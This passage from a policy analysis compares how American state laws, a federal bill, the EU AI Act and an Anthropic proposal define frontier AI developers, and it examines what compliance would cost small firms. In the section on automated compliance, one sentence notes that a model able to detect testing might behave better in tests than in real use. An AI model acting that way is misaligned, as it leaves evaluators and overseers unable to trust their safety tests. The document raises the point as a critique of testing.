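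| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (a guide) for basic duties; 10²⁵ for "systemic risk" | None | Basic: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months, large: $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; very large: $5 billion and $10 billion | All: reports on models and incidents. Large: framework, registration, yearly audit. Very large: continuous outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Framework and audit one year after enactment |
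| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million AI revenue a year, or $1 billion AI research spending a year | Safety framework, risk report every six months, outside evaluation, security programme | No amounts; fines rise with revenue and repeated violations | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment |

### How the definitions work

California's law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, or has started a training run that will. With each new model, it must publish a few basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and let safety staff report dangers without punishment. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will help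 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The more expensive duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the dangers of models they use internally. Only they can be fined under the law, and the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same law it planned a public computing cluster, which could help newcomers if the state funds it.

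New York now uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Some summaries still describe older terms. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate New York test of $100 million in computing costs, but the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) does not contain that test.

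New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is a little like the licences in Stigler's examples, but a developer only has to supply information and pay its share of the regulator's costs, without persuading an official that the market needs another company. New York and Illinois divide their regulators' costs "pro rata" among large developers without specifying whether that means equally or by revenue. Equal shares would be a fixed cost, though only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

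The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the most demanding state requirement. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer.

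The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would replace the three state laws. Scott Franklin, a congressman who supports it, says in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that it covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups. That is a fair description of the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against any frontier developer whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its sponsor hoped for a November hearing.

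The EU relies much less on the size of the company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, though its provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. Relative to turnover, the maximum fine is largest for small firms. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, it is €15 million for any firm with a turnover below €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times that amount. Such a penalty is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

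In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold than any of the American laws use. A developer would have to comply if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either had over $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the state laws, the proposal counts only revenue from AI and adjusts the revenue figure for inflation.

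### The five principles of November

Amodei's own essays are less exact than his company's framework. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI models to aircraft and proposed compulsory testing for "models above a threshold of compute", leaving the framework to supply the number. His November essay then set out five principles for legislation on frontier labs:

1. Labs must assess the risks of their models.
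2. Outsiders must test the models.
3. Evaluators must work inside the labs.
4. The government must be able to block risky training.
5. A lab must wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These principles don't define which companies they cover, so a company that spends $300 million a year on AI could not tell from them whether it was a frontier lab. The fifth principle also depends on what counts as "much stronger", which Lifland had to define himself when he estimated the effect of the wait.

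Sacks was therefore right to ask who would bear the costs. But Anthropic had published a definition in June that would exempt a company spending $300 million a year unless it earned more than $500 million from AI. If Congress wrote the November principles into law with that definition, the typical maker of a small custom model would have no obligations. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress left out the size tests.

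### Three imaginary firms

The first firm has ten employees, sells software that drafts insurance letters, and pays for online access to another company's model. None of the six texts gives it any duties as a model developer, now or later. The EU's rules help it a little, because they require its supplier to tell the firm what the model can do and how to build it into a product.

The firm could still suffer indirectly. If the government suspended its supplier's model under the FRONTIER Act, the firm might have nothing to sell until it switched to another model. Anthropic's framework would also let an agency restrict models already in use, in extreme cases. Customers face this risk even without new legislation. In June, Anthropic took two models offline.

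The second firm is a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and is about to train its first large model, with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In California it becomes a frontier developer when training begins. It must then publish basic facts about its model on release and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. New York and Illinois add similar duties in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. No state requires it to have a safety framework or an audit, or can fine it for missing a report, until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

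The FRONTIER Act would also put the laboratory in its lowest tier at first, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and the revenue thresholds. The laboratory would move up sooner than under state law, once it had earned more than $50 million over 36 months. If the act had been in force for over a year by then, the laboratory would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

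The EU would treat the laboratory more strictly. The laboratory would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. If it offered the model in Europe, it would have the same duties as Google to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it, even though it has no sales.

Anthropic's framework would also cover the laboratory in full, because it applies to any developer that spends over $1 billion a year, even one without revenue. Of the American texts, the one written by an incumbent is thus the hardest on a rich newcomer. Anthropic also wants regulators to hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, identical standards remove the advantage that a newcomer gets from looser rules. This partly supports the entrenchment claim, but the spending test also has a good safety reason,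 since a laboratory with no customers can build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year is also not the kind of struggling start-up that the fixed-cost argument is about.

The third firm publishes open-weight models. It earns $40 million a year, spends $200 million on AI, and trained its latest model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below the compute threshold of every American law. It is above the threshold in Anthropic's proposal, but the firm is too small to meet either of the size tests. In Europe, the firm has all the systemic-risk duties, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

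If its next model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the firm will enter the lowest tier in all three states, and the lowest tier of the federal bill if that passes. None of the state laws exempts open-weight models. The laws count letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so the firm would have to publish its report by the time it released the weights. The firm would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because its spending over three years is only $600 million.

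The EU excuses publishers of open-source models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from keeping technical documents for regulators and customers, and from appointing a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the publisher charges for the model.

### Whether the texts reach small custom models

Businesses usually make a custom model by fine-tuning, which is giving an existing model a comparatively small amount of extra training. All four American statutes and bills count fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a frontier model. This seems to support Sacks, because a small company that spent $500 adapting an enormous model would then have a frontier model of its own.

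California and New York avoid this result by defining a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company that spent $500 used far less than that, and the original developer's computation doesn't count toward its total.

The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act are less clear. Both define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using" enough computing power, and their definition of the model includes the original training run. The natural reading is still that the developer must have used that computing power itself. But if a court counted the computing power from the original run as well as the fine-tuning, a small firm that adapted a frontier model would have to publish the basic facts about it and report incidents.

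Illinois counts all of a company's revenue, so on this reading a bank with more than $500 million in revenue would become a large frontier developer, and need an annual audit, if it fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model. The legislature could remove the doubt by copying California's sentence. Anthropic's framework doesn't say who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned model, but its AI revenue test would normally exclude the bank.

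Of the six, only the EU has a specific rule for fine-tuning. A company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes take more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching that threshold would cost about $46 million at the prices assumed above. If the company doesn't know how much computation went into a systemic-risk model, it can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. That would cost about $4.6 million. A company that becomes a provider this way only has to document its own changes and new training data, unless the model carries systemic risk.

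The limit is much lower for a small original model. A third of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $46,000, which a ten-person company could well spend. So the EU's rules can apply to a small custom model, but mostly when the original is small too, and they then require a modest amount of paperwork.

Sacks's objection therefore fails against California's and New York's laws and applies only narrowly in Europe. In Illinois and Congress, it identifies a drafting problem worth fixing. It is premature against the November principles, because it isn't yet clear which models they would cover.

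### Whether the thresholds will stay where they are

Critics of these laws can reply that exemptions are easy to remove. A legislature that starts by regulating five rich companies may later extend the law to 500 others, when the regulator and auditors already exist and would benefit from more work. There is some evidence for this in SB 53, where the legislature predicts that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

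The texts differ in who can change the thresholds and how. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is the strongest protection for small developers in any of the texts. The EU gives officials the most power. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must change the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary, and it can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as the models above it. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

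A fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, as Ball argued. In the state laws, the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test, so its rules for general-purpose models will cover smaller and smaller companies unless the Commission raises the threshold.

Another objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. A model trained only on biology might be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger model trained on everything. SB 53 doesn't mention computation used to generate training data with a larger model. A company could therefore train a smaller model on a frontier model's answers, nearly match that model's abilities, and stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold can also cover a large model that turns out to be mediocre and harmless.

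Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and still prefer them, because a company can estimate its computation before it spends any money but learns what a model can do only after training and testing it. If the law applied to every model with dangerous capabilities, even small companies might have to pay for tests to find out whether they were exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would target the danger more directly, but it could cover the small developers that the present framework leaves out.

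The EU's combination seems the most sensible of these approaches, since it uses computation as a first guess and lets both the provider and the Commission argue that the guess is wrong. The drawback is that a small company can't be completely sure it will remain exempt, and arguing with the Commission takes lawyers.

### Duties that suit closed models better than open ones

Open-weight developers have a more specific complaint. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this with other people's copies, and users can train away the safeguards.

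The state laws mostly avoid requirements that open-weight developers couldn't meet. They require a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but the company can still publish those weights later. An open-weight developer can also describe its tests and report the incidents it hears about, although it will hear about fewer than a closed developer would. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report but not permission.

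Anthropic's framework could be much harder on open weights. One of its options would let an agency act if an evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model might pass because its developer monitors every user. Nobody can do that for an open model, so an equally capable one might fail. The agency could then fine the developer or stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, but it is hard to see how anyone could correct a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

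This is the most plausible way a rule could hurt Meta, which can easily afford an auditor. It would also suit Anthropic, whose main models are closed. But the difference in treatment reflects a real difference in danger, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that matters a great deal if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. An exemption for open weights would also let any developer escape the rule by publishing its model. A fairer version would have evaluators test an open model with its safeguards removed before release, and permit publication if it was still not dangerous. Many open-weight models would pass, but the most capable might not, and for those there may be no rule that protects both openness and safety.

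### Rules on how people use AI

Laws on frontier models exclude small firms because they apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computation. Laws on particular uses of AI usually cover small firms too, because a program that screens job applicants can be unfair whatever its size.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the main example. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, among other uses, and have no compute threshold or minimum revenue. If the ten-person company's software ranked job applicants instead of drafting insurance letters, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, design the system so people could oversee it, and complete a formal assessment before selling it. An employer that bought the software would also have duties,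 such as assigning someone to supervise it and telling its workers about it.

The Act lets small firms use simpler documentation. Their maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, whereas providers of general-purpose models face the higher of the two. Small firms also have more time to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

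Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, covering AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other important matters. It required developers of any size to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give their customers documentation. Businesses that used the systems had to assess their effects, though those with fewer than 50 employees could skip most of this if they didn't train the system on their own data. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but said he had reservations about its effect on the industry. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect.

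Sacks's worry about small custom models fits laws like these much better than frontier laws. A lender that fine-tunes a modest model to assess borrowers is far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but the EU's high-risk rules will still apply to it. That may be justified, because a rejected borrower suffers the same harm whatever the lender's size. But regulating uses instead of models in order to protect start-ups would remove the exemption they have under frontier laws.

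The FRONTIER Act would widen this difference. It would replace the state laws on catastrophic risk, so the largest developers would have one national set of safety rules. But it would leave the states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so a start-up selling hiring software might still have to follow different rules in every state where it had customers.

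## Cost estimates: what compliance with AI rules costs

In January 2026 an opinion piece in Fortune argued that American state laws were crushing AI start-ups. It relied on three figures that often come up in this debate. Compliance supposedly adds about 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, and California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. The self-driving start-up PerceptIn, which later went out of business, spent $344,000 on compliance for each deployment. Only the California figure is about an American state, and most of that cost has little to do with AI.

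### The 17 per cent

The 17 per cent comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission as it prepared the AI Act. They listed the tasks a company would have to do to meet five requirements for high-risk AI, such as checking its training data and keeping records, and estimated how long each would take, for a total of 343 hours. At €32 an hour that costs €10,977, and extra data, security testing and staff bring it to €29,277. This is 17 per cent of €170,000, their assumed cost of a typical AI system, which they took from online price guides.

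The result applies to a company that sells a high-risk system and previously did none of this work. Renda and colleagues assumed only 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. They also expected existing good practice and experience to reduce the cost to €18,629 by 2025, or 11 per cent of the system's value.

People soon began quoting the figure without these conditions. A DataGuidance headline gave it as 17 per cent of "total AI investment costs". Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, made the same mistake on a larger scale. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry think tank. His €31 billion matches the sum of Renda and colleagues' yearly totals for a law covering every AI system in Europe. Their totals for a law covering only high-risk systems add up to about €4.4 billion over the same five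 years, including certification. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats the larger number in its title.

CEPS, the research institute that led the study, rejected Mueller's figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It was right about the €31 billion. It also objected to his claim that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, but Mueller had a better case there. The original study gives a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (a set of documented procedures that an auditor can check). CEPS fairly replied that a company would pay less if it already had such a system or was launching a second product.

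The study's estimates for small companies are better evidence of a barrier to entry than the 17 per cent figure. Renda and colleagues treated half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system as fixed. By their method, a company with ten employees would pay between €120,000 and €250,000 in its first year, depending on whether it needs a full-time compliance officer. That is at least €12,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at a company with 100 employees. They warned that the upfront cost might keep small firms out of the market. But the figures came mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, and only six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought they were the most realistic. The final Act also allows small firms to use simpler documentation.

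The 17 per cent could also be too low. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and tripling that rate would raise the total to about €51,000, or 30 per cent of the development cost. Renda and colleagues left out consultancy fees and most outside legal advice, and did not estimate the cost of delay. They also called the €29,277 an annual cost but compared it with the one-off cost of development, so the share would grow if a company had to repeat the work every year.

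These are all costs of regulating particular uses of AI. They matter to a start-up that sells hiring software in Europe, but they are not evidence of what a frontier law such as SB 53 costs.

### California's $16,000

Fortune gives no source for its $16,000 figure. The official estimates come from economists whom California hired to assess its new privacy rules. Rinehart (2025) summarises them in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. The economists expected first-year costs of about $3.4 billion and recurring costs of $464 million to $927 million a year. Divided among all 52,326 businesses that California's privacy law covers, the recurring costs average $8,900 to $17,700 per business. Fortune's figure is therefore plausible as an average, though not necessarily for small firms.

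About two-thirds of the recurring cost is for cybersecurity audits, which a business may need even if it uses no AI. Rules on automated decisions account for roughly a quarter. The economists estimated that complying with those rules would take a business 240 to 360 hours of programming, costing $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year and 15 to 30 per cent of that in later years.

The estimates are also based on a draft of the rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Substantial New CCPA Regulations Inch Closer to Reality* (2024) reported that the draft would require audits of more than 25,000 businesses. The regulator greatly narrowed the rules in May 2025 before adopting them in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). A business now needs an audit if, for example, it makes at least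 half its revenue from selling or sharing Californians' personal information (Mayer Brown, 2026). Another test concerns businesses that handle the data of at least 250,000 residents or households. Many software start-ups would meet neither test.

Rinehart suspected that officials underestimate compliance costs, so he asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours required. He asked about the California rules and a reporting rule that the Biden administration had proposed for developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

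| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

ChatGPT's first-year cost estimates were often lower than the official ones, so Rinehart's conclusion that the chatbots consistently predicted higher costs is true only of the later years. For the federal rule, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's.

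Even if the three chatbots had agreed perfectly, their estimates would have been weak evidence. They had no timesheets from companies that had done the work, and they were trained on much of the same text, so their answers were not independent. Asking them to act as compliance officers may also have led them to list more tasks. Nobody could check the answers, because the rules were not yet in force. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". A better experiment would ask chatbots about an older rule for which companies had recorded their hours.

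His criticism of the official wage rates is stronger. California's economists assumed that employees would do a risk assessment for $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. A small company without such employees might have to pay a consultant $148 an hour, or about $17,760 in total. But official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

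### PerceptIn's $344,000

Fortune says that PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulation but paid more than $344,000 per project. The figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive, although Fortune attributes their analysis to Harvard Kennedy School researchers.

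The $344,000 is the average compliance cost of one deployment of self-driving vehicles, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. Wu and Liu describe three projects, none of them in the United States. In China, which had no detailed testing standards, the company spent $300,000 a year on a test site to convince officials that its vehicles were safe. In Japan it spent $500,000 on preparation and publicity to win the government's trust. In a European city it budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 to deal with regulators, but needed 400 days and $200,000 because every answer led to more questions. Fortune compared the budget for the European project with the average for all projects, and blamed American rules for the difference.

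Fortune also reports that a 200 per cent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13 per cent profit margin into a 7 per cent loss. Wu and Liu invented this start-up as an illustration. They gave it revenue of $2 million and assumed that its fixed compliance cost rises from $200,000 to $600,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't evidence that any real law costs that much.

PerceptIn's troubles support part of Fortune's argument. In *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*, Wu and Liu (2021) report that regulatory work consumed 42 per cent of the company's annual budget, and that its safety data from California gave it no advantage when it applied for a permit in Indiana. A single national standard would have helped. But PerceptIn was putting driverless vehicles among pedestrians, which regulators would have examined closely under any system. Wu and Liu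 blame the lack of standard rules, and they want an AI agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. That is more regulation than most people who quote their $344,000 figure want.

### A survey of small technology firms

The App Association (ACT), a trade group, commissioned the pollster TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. TechnoMetrica asked firms that use AI about their savings and access to new models, and firms that develop AI products about delays and product changes. In Europe, 58 per cent of developers said regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44 per cent in the United States. Six in ten European firms reported delayed access to frontier models. More than a third of European developers had removed or downgraded features, though *Europe’s AI rules slow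 tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) notes that 60 per cent had not.

ACT says it speaks for small firms, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of ACT's funding came from Apple. In its report on the survey, ACT argues against the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how Apple runs its app store, and quotes a member who complains that Apple's new features reach Europe late. The respondents may still have answered honestly, since ACT's interests are more likely to have affected which questions it asked and how it used the answers.

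ACT calculated that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is money that firms would supposedly have saved by using new AI models sooner. ACT multiplied a typical firm's operating costs of $1.75 million by the length of the delay and by several fractions, such as the share of firms facing delays. For a one-year delay, the result is $313,000, or about 18 per cent of operating costs.

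But ACT's formula leaves out the percentage of costs that AI saves. European firms that saved money with AI reported a median saving of 8.9 per cent, so the formula counts all of a firm's affected costs as lost savings when the firm would have saved less than a tenth of them. With that percentage included, a one-year delay costs about $28,000 in lost savings and a three-month delay about $7,000. Adding ACT's estimate of lost revenue gives a total of $38,000 to $90,000.

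Even the figure for lost revenue is partly an assumption. ACT did not ask firms how much they had lost, and assumed that those that lost clients lost 5 to 10 per cent of their revenue. It applied this loss to 29 per cent of all firms, although 29 per cent seems to be the share that lost clients among developers that had suffered delays.

The comparison with the United States is more useful than the dollar figures. The United States has no general AI law, yet 44 per cent of American developers blame regulation for delays, so much of the European figure must also have causes other than the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply when ACT published the results in October 2025. Privacy law, competition law and uncertainty about future rules are more likely causes.

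### What frontier rules cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice costs a developer. The nearest American equivalent is the Biden administration's reporting rule. Officials expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with it, or about 333 hours each. If lawyers did all the work at the wage California assumed, each company would pay about $34,000 a year, which is 0.02 per cent of the $140 million cost of a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. Trade associations said the estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of that training run.

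*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the act that was stricter than the final law. It assumed that a company would assign five extra people to test each model for at least three months, hire outside evaluators, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Its cautious assumptions included San Francisco salaries. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and published the estimate to show that developers could afford them.

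| Training computation | Compliance cost per model | Share of total investment | Share of the cost of renting chips for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 8% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 64% |

The Future Society's percentages compare the cost of compliance with a developer's total investment, including a year's salaries and chips it could reuse. The last column compares it with the cost of renting chips for a single training run, at the prices assumed earlier. That comparison exaggerates the burden because it leaves out salaries and failed experiments, while The Future Society's method probably understates it for a newcomer that rents its chips. By either method, compliance is cheap at the threshold in the American state laws. It is also almost a fixed cost, since a model that takes 100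 times as much computation costs less than twice as much to check.

This is why the thresholds matter so much. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.3 per cent of it on checking one model at 10²⁶ FLOP. The open-weight firm in the earlier example, with revenue of $40 million, would spend almost 4 per cent. If a legislature lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and dropped the revenue test, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would have to spend about 45 per cent. Sacks's objection would be right in that case, even though the same rule would cost Anthropic a trivial share of its revenue.

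The estimate also depends on how the law defines an evaluation. The Future Society allowed about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest models. Anthropic's reported evaluation contract with Accenture is worth $200 million a year, which would be 40 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Amodei wants the law to put evaluators inside every frontier lab. Unless they cost far less than Accenture, that requirement could keep out even a well-funded challenger.

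### Delay and uncertainty

People often quote a single figure for compliance without saying whether a company pays it once or every year.

| Rule | One-off or first-year cost | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, company of 100 with no quality system | €193,000–330,000 to set up | €71,400, also due in the first year |
| California automated decisions | $21,874–32,810 | About $3,300–9,800 |
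| Stricter EU draft, model at 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.41 million | Most of it again for each new model |

Over five years, the company in the first row would spend more on maintaining its quality system than on setting it up. But incumbents have to pay for maintenance too. The set-up cost is more of a barrier to newcomers, because they must pay it before they have sold anything.

Delay can be expensive for a start-up. PerceptIn waited at least eight months for permission after its vehicles were technically ready. A start-up that spends $150,000 a month on salaries and rent would use up $1.2 million in that time without earning anything from the product, while a large company could cover its expenses from other sales. Current state laws on frontier AI largely avoid this problem because a developer can publish its report and release its model on the same day. A rule that requires approval before release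 could hurt a newcomer badly even if the application were free.

Some of the cost comes from not knowing what a rule requires, which is why PerceptIn's European project took 20 times as long as planned. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) reviews research on several industries and finds more consistent evidence that uncertainty discourages investment than that regulation itself does. In one study it cites, the first company to make a new kind of medical device took about a third longer to get American approval than the companies that followed. The gap shrank when regulators published clear guidance. Uncertainty hurts small firms more because they have fewer lawyers and can't afford to wait.

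The EU has created much of this uncertainty. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that most of these standards would be finished only months before the original deadline of August 2026. About 35 were planned, and a company may need 6 to 12 months to implement one. The EU has since postponed the deadline, which gives companies more time but also prolongs the uncertainty.

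Clearer drafting can remove some of these costs without weakening a rule. If Illinois settled how its law treats fine-tuning, for example, a bank would not have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it needs an annual audit.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

AI may eventually do much of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to test models, watch for security incidents, write reports and keep up with changes in the law. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI but agree that cheaper compliance would make the choice less painful.

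They propose that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Experts now test for this largely by hand, and small developers may be unable to afford such testing. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test could wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless models and miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.

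This would address the fixed-cost problem more directly than a compute threshold, which exempts small firms but doesn't lower the cost for a firm that crosses it. A trigger would limit the cost for every firm, and $10,000 is less than a tenth of what The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation of even the smallest models it considered.

The main danger is that a model that can help make a pathogen may arrive before the automated test does, and then the law would not apply when people most needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and accept that a trigger suits legislators who worry more about regulating too early than too late. They hope the trigger would encourage companies to build the test, but a developer that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason not to help.

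It would also be hard to prove that the test was good enough. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, without a miss. That many dangerous models may not exist. A model that can detect testing might also behave better in the test than in use.

Some compliance costs will remain however capable AI becomes. Software can't guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, and some tests need people to act as attackers. If only a few companies sold compliance software, they could charge high prices. The sellers might well be the frontier developers, since they have the most capable models, and a newcomer would then have to buy the software from the companies it was competing with.

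A trigger could also replace compliance costs with uncertainty. A start-up budgeting for the next two years would know that the law might cost it only $10,000 per model, but not when the law would take effect.

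## Natural experiments: what earlier regulation did to market entry

Besides forecasting what a regulation will cost, economists can count how many firms entered or left the market after earlier laws took effect. It is much harder to work out how many would have entered or left without those laws.

In American banking, it is hard to separate the effect of regulation on entry from the effect of the economy. Well over 100 new banks opened each year before the financial crisis of 2008, but fewer than one a year opened afterwards. Congress greatly tightened bank regulation in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, and *The Dodd-Frank Act and Small Bank Creation* (Ruhl, 2019) links the decline to the burden the act put on small banks. But the crisis had also left a weak economy and very low interest rates, which make banking less profitable. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) used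 data from 1976 to 2013 to model the decision to open a bank. It found that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any new rules, which leaves at most a quarter for regulation to explain. Adams and Gramlich both worked at the Federal Reserve, which regulates banks and so has some interest in this answer.

### How a natural experiment works

In a natural experiment, an event such as a new law affects some firms and not others, for reasons unrelated to how well they would otherwise have done. The unaffected firms then show roughly what would have happened without the law.

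Suppose start-ups in each of two regions receive 100 investments a month. One region passes a privacy law. A year later, its start-ups receive 90 a month, while those in the other region receive 120. Comparing the first region before and after the law gives a fall of 10 per cent. But if both regions would have grown equally without the law, its start-ups would have received 120, so the law caused a fall of 25 per cent. Economists call the second method difference-in-differences.

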